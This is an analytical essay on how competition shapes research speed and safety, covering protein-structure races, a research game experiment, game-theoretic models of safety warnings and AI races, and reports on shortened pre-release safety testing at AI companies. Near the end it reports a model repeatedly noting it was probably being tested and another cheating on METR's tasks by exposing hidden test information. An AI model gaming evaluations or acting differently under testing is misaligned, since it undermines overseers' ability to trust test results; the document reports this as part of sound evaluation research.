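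Ordinary laboratories and structural-genomics groups produced structures of similar quality for proteins of low potential. As potential rose, quality fell much faster in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate made scientists finish high-potential structures over four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations. Quality also fell somewhat in the structural-genomics groups, either because they cared a little about priority or because high-potential proteins are harder to solve.

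The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on time. Hill and Stein could measure only the time from collecting the X-ray data to uploading the structure, which leaves out the slow work of growing crystals and includes writing the paper. Structural-genomics groups took 0.6 years on average and ordinary laboratories took 1.7, largely because the genomics groups wrote so few papers. A long gap is therefore a poor sign of careful work when comparing different kinds of team.

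A survey experiment avoids some of these problems. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, that the chance of another team working on something very similar was either below 10% or above 90%. Those told the higher chance said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks overall, although the drop was 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. People may not like to admit that they would skip checks, so the true effect could be larger.

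Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in other fields, including immunology, optics and social psychology. They contacted nearly 100,000 people and received 8,237 complete answers, a response rate of about 8%. In every field, researchers planned to spend less time on a project when they expected a rival, and in nearly every field they also planned fewer checks. The respondents may not be typical, but the pattern is clearly not limited to protein research.

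Designing a drug around a protein requires a fairly precise structure, but about 35% of structures from ordinary laboratories missed a commonly suggested resolution limit. Later teams eventually recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improved version took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and its makers usually had to start from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including many that improved nothing, so the true cost is probably well below it.

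Structural biologists once had an informal way to avoid such races. When a scientist announced that she had grown crystals of a protein, others would usually leave her to work out its structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. The data end in 2018, before AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures without experiments. Researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions in July 2021 (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*), so competition over proteins may be quite different now.

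### Competition in a guessing game

An experiment can show more directly that competition causes haste, though only in an artificial setting. For *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019), Tiokhin and Derex recruited 260 students at Arizona State University. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles, clicked on tiles to reveal whether they were yellow or blue, and guessed which colour was more common. Tiokhin and Derex calculated that a student who finds six yellow tiles among the first seven can be about 88% sure that yellow is more common. Revealing more tiles would make her surer, but it takes time.

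Some students played alone for 20 minutes, winning 15 cents for each correct guess and losing 15 cents for each wrong one. Others played the same grids against the recorded performance of an earlier student who had played alone. If that student had already guessed correctly, the slower player neither won nor lost money. These payoffs are close to those in the model above, because a wrong guess loses as much as a correct one wins and coming second earns nothing.

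When students could reveal one tile per second, those facing a competitor revealed 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0) and were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. This happened even though every mistake brought an immediate penalty. A scientist who publishes a false finding may not face a penalty until years later, if ever.

Tiokhin and Derex also tested whether competition makes people work harder. In a second version of the experiment, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before revealing each tile, so they could beat their rival by calculating faster. Competition again reduced the number of tiles they revealed, this time by 3.1, and their accuracy by 7 points. The students did not solve the problems any faster, although earlier experiments had found that competition increases effort. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that the students may have found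 it easier to guess early than to calculate faster.

The competitors were recordings of people who had felt no pressure, so the game couldn't produce the spiral described above. Two students who each knew the other was hurrying might have revealed even fewer tiles.

### What carries over to AI companies

The direction of these effects probably carries over to AI companies, but their size doesn't. A biologist who hurries saves months and risks a blurry structure, while an AI developer may save only days and risks a false claim, an unfair comparison or a missing citation.

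Hill and Stein expect similar results in fields where researchers agree on which problems matter, lose something by coming second, and improve their work through steady effort. AI developers meet the first condition well, since they compete on the same benchmarks and famous mathematical problems. How much they lose by coming second is uncertain. The third condition fits a proof less well, since a proof is either valid or not, than it fits the announcement's account of earlier work and of how much help the model had, which extra days reliably improve.

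Companies can also respond to competition by putting more staff and computing power into checking, which raises *μ*, whereas a biologist can't make a crystal grow faster by hiring people. A company with paying customers and shareholders may also have more to lose from a public mistake than a student playing for 15 cents.

A mistake matters less to the developer when outsiders are unlikely to notice it, as with a benchmark score from an internal model. If this halves the expected loss *L* in the model, a developer facing a *λ* of 0.1 stops checking altogether. Later corrections may not help much either. Three years is a long wait for a better protein structure, but an AI model will be obsolete by then, and few people will care what its original score should have been.

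Lean can make *μ* high for the proof itself, but it doesn't check whether another mathematician had the main idea ten years earlier. Suppose that a developer with a very close rival considers only the proof when choosing when to publish, and so publishes after 19 hours, as in the table. If it checks for errors in the proof at a rate of 3 per day and for missing credit at a rate of 0.3 per day, it would by then have found about 91% of the errors but only about 22% of the omissions.

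## How news of a rival's progress changes a developer's pace

A developer deciding when to publish has to guess how close its rivals are, and revises that guess when it hears news of their progress. If a rival is a few months ahead and most customers have yet to choose a supplier, the developer may bring its next training run forward to catch up, a response economists call pursuit. If the rival has already signed the customers or published the proof, the news is discouraging, and the developer is better off working on something else.

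News of a rival's progress can speed a developer up or slow it down, depending largely on how far apart the two are. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reviews older models of research races, in which firms are most willing to increase their effort when they are close together. News can also encourage a rival by showing that a task is possible. In one of those models, by Choi, nobody knows beforehand how hard the first stage is, so one firm's success there makes the other more optimistic about its own chances. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a recent case in which OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

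### Why a safety warning can speed up a rival

If a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into widely used software, it may want to warn the software's maintainers. But competitors will read the warning too, and they may conclude that the model is also quite good at everything else.

Ding's model has two developers. One has just tested a new AI model, and only that developer knows whether the test produced solid evidence of danger, whether its project is advanced, and what it would cost to prepare a public warning. An "advanced" project has reached a valuable milestone, but the rival could still catch up. Preparing a warning includes checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers. The rival knows how common each situation is but sees only whether a warning appears. Nobody can issue a warning without evidence, so if the rival sees one, it knows the danger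 is real.

A warning is also a sign of progress because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. A rival that sees a warning learns that rushing is riskier than it thought and that it may be falling behind. It speeds up only if it thinks the other developer's chance of being advanced is at least *u*, the point at which the gain from catching up covers the costs and the added risk. Among projects with dangerous findings, let *q* be the share that are advanced. If *q* is no higher than *u*, warnings never make the rival speed up.

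Advanced developers have a larger lead to lose, so they lose *K_H* when a rival pursues, while less advanced developers lose a smaller amount, *K_L*. Either kind gains *b* from issuing a warning, which includes the benefit of safer software and any outside reward. If the rival pursues after a share *x* of warnings, an advanced developer issues one only when preparing it costs less than *b* − *K_H* *x*. The limit for a less advanced developer is higher, at *b* − *K_L* *x*, so it issues warnings more often on the same evidence. Preparation costs are spread evenly between 0 and *C*, so the share of each kind that issues a warning is its limit divided by *C*.

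The rival takes this silence into account. If it pursued after every warning, so many advanced developers would keep quiet that the remaining warnings wouldn't be worth chasing. If it never pursued, advanced developers would report as often as the others, and chasing would pay. Unless *b* is very large, the outcome lies in between. When *q* is greater than *u*, the rival pursues with probability

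*x* = *b*/*b*†, where *b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K_H* − *K_L*)/(*q* − *u*)

and it pursues after every warning once *b* reaches *b*†.

With *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K_H* = 4, *K_L* = 2 and *C* = 10, *b*† = 4 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2)/0.2 = 5.6. A reward of 2.8 is half of that, so the rival pursues after half of the warnings. An advanced developer expects to lose 4 × 0.5 = 2 from pursuit, which leaves 0.8 of the reward, so it reports 8% of its dangerous findings. A less advanced developer expects to lose 1, which leaves 1.8, so it reports 18%. Out of 100 dangerous findings, advanced developers report 60 × 0.08 = 4.8 and the others report 40 × 0.18 = 7.2. The advanced share of warnings is 4.8/12 = 40%, the level at which the rival is indifferent between pursuing and not pursuing.

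| | Advanced developers that report | Less advanced developers that report | Rival's belief that a public warning comes from an advanced developer | Pursuit after a public warning | Dangerous findings followed by pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 2.8 | 8% | 18% | 0.4 | 50% | 6% |
| *b* = 4.2 | 12% | 27% | 0.4 | 75% | 13.5% |
| *b* = 2.8, with a confidential channel worth 2.4 | 24% | 26% | 0.4 | 10% | 1.7% |

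Raising the reward by 50% increases the number of warnings by 50% but more than doubles pursuit. A regulator who checked whether the warnings were true, or how advanced the developers issuing them were, would see no change, because the rival's belief stays at 0.4. The larger reward attracts some advanced developers, and the rival pursues just often enough to deter others.

In the last row, a developer can instead report privately to the people who fix software, without the rival knowing. Private reports are worth slightly less because they reach fewer defenders. About half of the advanced developers that report do so privately, pursuit falls from 50% to 10%, and both kinds of developer report more. The result assumes that private reports never leak.

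Ding proves that if a developer issues warnings only to avoid an accident that would also hurt it, they make accidents less likely, even when the rival sometimes responds with pursuit. Such a developer would spend resources on a warning and accept the pursuit only if the protection outweighed the added danger. This guarantee no longer holds if the developer also receives an outside reward, such as publicity. In Ding's example, protective work cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit adds 4, so warnings stop helping once the rival pursues after 75% of them. With those figures, the smaller reward in the table makes accidents less likely, but the larger one does not.

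The model doesn't depend on companies choosing at random whether to speed up, which they presumably don't do. If rivals differ in how much it costs them to accelerate, some pursue and others don't, and the belief rises slightly with the reward instead of staying fixed. The assumption that the rival can still catch up matters more.

### When an announcement puts rivals off

When a lead is too large to close, news of it makes chasing the leader less attractive, so the developers furthest ahead have the most reason to announce their progress. Ding contrasts the warning model with two papers about this motive. Kocourek and Kováč's *Revealing private information in a patent race* (2026) shows when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. In *Strategic disclosure in R&D races* (2026), Shao and colleagues study milestones that encourage a rival by showing that a task is feasible,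 but also discourage it by showing that the announcing firm has pulled ahead. Firms therefore announce when they expect the discouraging effect to be stronger.

A developer in these models announces its progress because it wants the rival to stop, whereas one in Ding's model may do so to warn people, even though it knows the rival will speed up.

AI companies probably face both situations. A developer that falls behind in general models has reason to try to catch up, because leads are short and customers switch easily. But once a correct proof is published, other developers gain little by proving the same theorem. A rumour of a proof can start a race that publication would have prevented, because a rival may still finish first.

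### Whether it is safer to know how far ahead a rival is

Developers also learn about each other from benchmark scores, staff who change jobs, and customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that such knowledge generally reduces safety. The paper is about a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, where the prize and the danger are both far larger than in an ordinary product launch.

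Each team in the model has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much they mind losing. Otherwise it causes a disaster and everyone gets 0.

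With two teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's expects to win half the time. If it cuts its precautions by one percentage point from full safety, its chances of winning and of causing a disaster each rise by half a point, so it gains nothing. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When both capabilities are public, the leader lowers its safety level until the other team no longer thinks it worthwhile to go lower. The closer the other team is, the further the leader has to lower it.

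Once the leader is ahead by 1 or more, the second team gives up, which makes the race safer because the leader can take every precaution. With these numbers, that happens in only a quarter of races. In the rest, the teams are close enough that knowing a rival's progress can do harm.

Armstrong and colleagues note an exception. When capability matters little and teams don't much mind losing, making both teams' capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. With *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, for instance, the chance of disaster is 67% with public information and 78% with private information. The chance is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows even its own capability, but it is hard to see how a company that tests its own models could avoid knowing.

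*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, companies can hold back to a safer pace and respond if a rival speeds up. A company that secretly switches from half speed to full speed gains 30 days' worth of progress if its rival takes 60 days to notice, but only 5 if the rival notices in 10. When the risk is moderate, restraint lasts only if companies detect such cheating quickly enough, so they can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they release a model. When the risk is too small, no amount of monitoring can sustain restraint. A race in which every company goes at full speed is also always possible.

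The two models give different results because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once, so they can use what they know only to compete harder. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use that knowledge to enforce restraint. AI developers watch each other over many releases, which fits the second model better, but publishing more about their progress would help only if they already had some intention of going slowly.

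### The Mythos Preview warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to the model to repair their software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

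Ding opens with this case, and it fits the model's central assumption well. Anthropic attributed its new AI model's hacking skill to general ability at coding and reasoning. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that the danger did not come from specialised training in cybersecurity. Anyone who believed the warning therefore had good reason to think Anthropic was ahead more broadly.

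Rivals hardly needed to infer this, however, because Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tasks. Ding's model leaves out such direct reports by design. Google, a rival, was also one of the launch partners. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview too and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up over earlier models in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

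The news had also leaked. On 26 March, twelve days before the announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft blog post where anyone could find it. The draft described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and considered it the most capable it had built.

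OpenAI made several moves in the weeks that followed. On 9 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. On 14 April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions for approved security workers, and said it would expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of people. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview on 21 April, according to Ding. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a week after Anthropic released its latest model.

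These events may not be a chain of cause and effect, because OpenAI launched its access programme in February, before both the leak and the warning. Willison (2026) noted the February date but also described GPT-5.4-Cyber as apparently "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI traced its work with defenders back to 2023 and presented the new model as preparation for more capable ones, though a company would rather look as though it had planned everything.

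The case that GPT-5.5 was a reaction is weaker still. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies it as the model codenamed Spud. Just before the Mythos leak, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that OpenAI had finished the first main stage of training Spud and expected to have it within a few weeks. OpenAI was also shutting down its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for Spud. The company had other reasons to hurry. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, argued early on 7 April that everything depended on Spud as OpenAI prepared to sell shares, because ChatGPT was losing users to Google's Gemini and Anthropic was putting pressure on OpenAI's sales to businesses.

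Mythos may still have had an effect. In the nineteen days between the leak and 14 April, OpenAI could have moved a release forward by a few days or adapted GPT-5.4 sooner than it had intended. Checking this would require its internal schedules from before 26 March. In Ding's model, the dangerous kind of acceleration means starting a training run sooner or moving staff and computing power to an urgent push for capability. Opening a defensive tool to more security workers is neither of these, even if OpenAI did it in response to Mythos.

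When a developer does what a rival did earlier, it may be responding to something else. In June 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected customers before a wider release, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman told employees the federal government had asked for the staggered release and would approve access customer by customer. If so, OpenAI was responding to the government, whatever it thought of Anthropic's example.

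### OpenAI's "code red"

The best-documented case of pursuit came four months before Mythos, after Google released Gemini 3. On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he asked them to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising. This nearly fits Ding's definition of acceleration, since OpenAI moved people to an immediate push, but the trigger was a rival's successful product rather than a safety warning.

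Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025). Natural 20 (2026), a newsletter that relays other people's reporting, said in April that Google had a "strike force" and that people inside Google DeepMind believed Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini. The newsletter is weaker evidence than the OpenAI memo, though what it describes is not surprising.

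Accounts differ on whether the code red also changed a release date. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. Citing sources close to the company's plans, TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* had reported that OpenAI moved the launch up from later in the month in direct response to Gemini 3. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

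OpenAI executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3, telling reporters that they had been working on the model for many months, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not why the model came out that week. Fortune (2025) added that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so it existed before the memo.

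The long development time is weak evidence about whether OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-5.2, because a company can release a nearly finished model two weeks early. Simo's statement contradicts the reports about timing, and no public document shows which is right. The available evidence supports the claim that Google's progress changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but doesn't show whether it shortened the final work on GPT-5.2.

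Altman said after the launch of Gemini 3 that it had affected ChatGPT less than he had feared, and Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that he expected to end the code red in January. By the time he said this, OpenAI had put its advertising and agent projects on hold.

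## Launch dates and the time left for safety testing

Accounts still conflict on whether OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward because of Gemini 3. Rival launches often land close together, and each time some reporters conclude that one company timed its launch against the other. The date matters for safety as well as publicity, because outside testers usually get a model only in the last few weeks before release. If a company launches earlier than planned, the lost time is likely to come out of their testing.

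### Launches that came close together

S&P Global (2026) described a "flurry" of launches in late 2025 that began with Google's Gemini 3 and continued with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) records that Moonshot and Elon Musk's xAI announced models on the same day in July. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) counted four developers with major releases in one week around the start of September. The dates for later that month come from Runeval's *Model Radar*, a timeline that links each entry to an official source.

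| Date | Releases | How close |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November to 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | 23 days from first to last |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | Minutes |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Grok 4.5 | Same day |
| Around the start of September 2026 | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta | Same week |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Same day |
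| 28 and 29 September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | One day |
| 7 and 13 October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5, general release of Gemini 4 Argon | Six days |
| 9 to 18 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, three versions of Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 | Launches on five days out of ten |

Developers now launch so often that some of these dates would coincide by chance. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted 23 flagship releases from seven developers in early 2026, on average eight days apart. At that rate, 23 releases take about six months, or 131 working days. If each fell on a random working day, there would be (23 × 22 / 2) / 131 = 1.9 same-day pairs on average, and an 87% chance of at least one. Some of those pairs would come from a single company, so the figures for rivals are slightly lower. OpenAI and Anthropic, with five releases each in that period, would have about an 18% chance of launching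 on the same day.

Whether launching within minutes of each other is much less likely than launching on the same day depends on when companies normally publish. If two companies each pick a random moment in the same four-hour window on the same day, they will publish within 15 minutes of each other about 12% of the time. If both always publish at 10 a.m. California time, they will publish that close together whenever they share a date.

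In the month from 13 September to 13 October, OpenAI released two models, each within a day of one of Anthropic's three releases. Only 8 of the 22 working days were that close to an Anthropic launch, so the chance that two random dates would both fall among them is (8/22) × (7/21), or 12%. Three of the five models launched in ten days in November were versions of Gemini 4, and a company naturally releases a family of models close together. At Segreto's rate of 1.25 releases in ten days, five or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but the chance is about 13% if the Gemini models count as one launch. Picking out the busiest ten days of a year also makes launches look unusually clustered, even if their timing is random.

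These calculations are crude, and there seems to be no published statistical test of whether launches cluster, although the data for one exist. Borri and colleagues list 29 releases by leading developers with a primary source for each date, and GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* draws on 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. A researcher could shift one company's launch dates forwards or backwards by a random number of weeks, count how many then fall close to a rival's, and repeat this thousands of times. If the real dates had more close pairs than nearly all the shifted ones, chance would be a poor explanation for the clustering.

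Even that result would not show that companies react to each other, because they may be choosing dates for the same reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertised during the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026, which would put their launches in the same week even if neither was watching the other. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar burst around the Lunar New Year, when Chinese users are online a lot and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all released models. It argues that developers coordinate implicitly, since each knows that the others will launch then. This is plausible, but the only evidence the paper gives for it is a list of releases.

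OODA Loop, a trade publication, wrote that OpenAI timed GPT-5.3-Codex "to land at the exact same moment" as Opus 4.6. It gave no source and said the launch was on a Wednesday, although 5 February was a Thursday. Evidence of intent would have to come from internal schedules or from the embargo times each company gave journalists. The reports about GPT-5.2 remain the best evidence of deliberate timing, because they cite people who knew of a changed date. Most close launches probably begin as coincidences, and a company with a finished model then has some choice of day and hour.

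### Which tests come last

Developers can run automated tests throughout training, but testing how the product will behave requires a nearly final version, preferably with its safeguards attached. This testing therefore happens late, as does writing the system card. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, developers have to cut both short.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers less time to check new models for safety. Its report drew on eight people familiar with the testing, who described less thorough tests with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who was testing OpenAI's models at the time thought the company should have been taking more care, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts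 safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Another person told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply has some merit, since a company can reuse one model's tests on the next in hours, and it would be unreasonable to expect six months of testing for a small update. Automation helps much less when a model can do something nobody has written a test for, as in the case the GPT-4 tester described.

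The sources were anonymous, but published documents show that short testing periods were common at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines figures from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), figures collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen), and a date from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). METR and Apollo Research are independent evaluators, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

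| Model | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | External evaluators | 1 week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | 12 days from first access to launch |
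| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, gives 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Only GPT-5's evaluation came close to that length. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had six days to deal with it or delay the release.

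Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. They can try standard prompts and public benchmarks, but they rarely have time to design a new test, adapt an old one to the model, or rerun one that failed. Longer access also has drawbacks, because the developer has to assign staff to help and the model may change so much during a month of testing that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

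Apollo had only a short period to test Opus 4.6 before its launch. It received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, and found no egregious misbehaviour. However, remarks that it was probably being tested appeared so often in the model's output that Apollo thought the results would mean little without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken a good deal of time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, within minutes of the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. It is unknown whether Apollo would have reached a verdict with another month.

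More time before launch doesn't solve every testing problem. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In some cases, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about a task's hidden tests. The result depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts that it was a poor measure of ability. METR could fix some of its tasks with a few more weeks, but a model good at finding loopholes may find new ones.

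*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that testers can often only send the model questions and read its answers, and that they rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. Testers who can also inspect the model's internal calculations, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities, may learn more in one week than testers without that access learn in three.

### Safety reports that came after the launch

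A developer can test a model before launch and still publish the results late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. The first version of the card was only a few pages long. Google said that it publishes a card when a model becomes generally available, and that it had tested this one before release. But people were already using the model, and calling it experimental did not change the risks they faced.

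xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with benchmark scores and no system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The delay doesn't show that xAI skipped the tests, but for six weeks nobody outside could tell.

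At a rate of one flagship release every eight days, five more would come out during a six-week wait for a model card. Buyers see launch-day scores while they are choosing a model, so a rushed developer has more reason to finish the scores than the safety report.

### Clauses that respond to a rival's release

A rival's launch can also change a developer's own safeguard requirements. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its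 safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk, its highest level, if a rival had already released a similar one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. An older version had a footnote much like OpenAI's clause. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it would delay development if it both considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Atlas Daily reported the change under the headline *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

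The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the government's response, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). If an attacker can get an equally capable model elsewhere in two weeks, withholding one delays the attacker by at most two weeks. The company that withholds its model loses customers, and perhaps its influence over how others behave.

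A rival's release rarely gives everyone access at once. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3. Customers could use the model on Moonshot's servers from 16 July 2026, but the files needed to run it independently were released eleven days later. Even then, only people with powerful servers could run it, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. A second company that dropped its safeguards on 17 July could therefore have helped attackers who would not be able to use K3 until later, or at all.

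A stronger objection is that the developer decides when the clause applies and benefits from interpreting it loosely. OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but they depend on comparing its safeguards with a rival's, which it can see only partly. If two companies each promise to stay safer than the other, at most one can succeed, but both may believe they have. If one underestimates the other's safeguards and relaxes its own, the other then has a less careful rival and can invoke the same clause. Public notice helps because outsiders can object, but it doesn't stop the two companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other.

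Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, objects to the whole argument from competition. According to Atlas Daily, he says companies resisted regulation for years and so created the race they now cite as an excuse. This criticism has some force against the industry as a whole, but it is less useful to a single company that would welcome a law and doesn't have one.

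According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, a departing researcher called Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners, but he feared that competition could eventually push even a careful company to accept greater risks.

### Models held back

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had just concluded in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. OpenAI delayed a valuable product even though its closest rival had announced no similar pause, which suggests that companies don't always put the launch date first.

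OpenAI's delay of Astra was short. Axios was reporting it by 14 August, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September. By then OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet its critical threshold, and it limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, a plan that Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had reported the day before. Restricting part of a model is a useful compromise because the company can keep roughly to its schedule while it keeps testing the dangerous part.

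OpenAI said that stronger protections justified the release. It also reported in its account of the launch that a new model must now pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model acts against its developers' intentions, before OpenAI's own staff can use it. This change may matter more than the delay, because the company usually hasn't announced a launch date at that stage and so doesn't have to finish the test in time for one.

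Mills (2026) reported much stronger claims in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people told her that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think the companies can release them safely. Some wanted training to stop. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so harmed the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

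Employees have no obvious commercial reason to say that their best products are unsafe, and the companies did not deny holding models back. But the sources are anonymous, and a company can keep a model private for ordinary reasons. In August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. Its staff still used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data.

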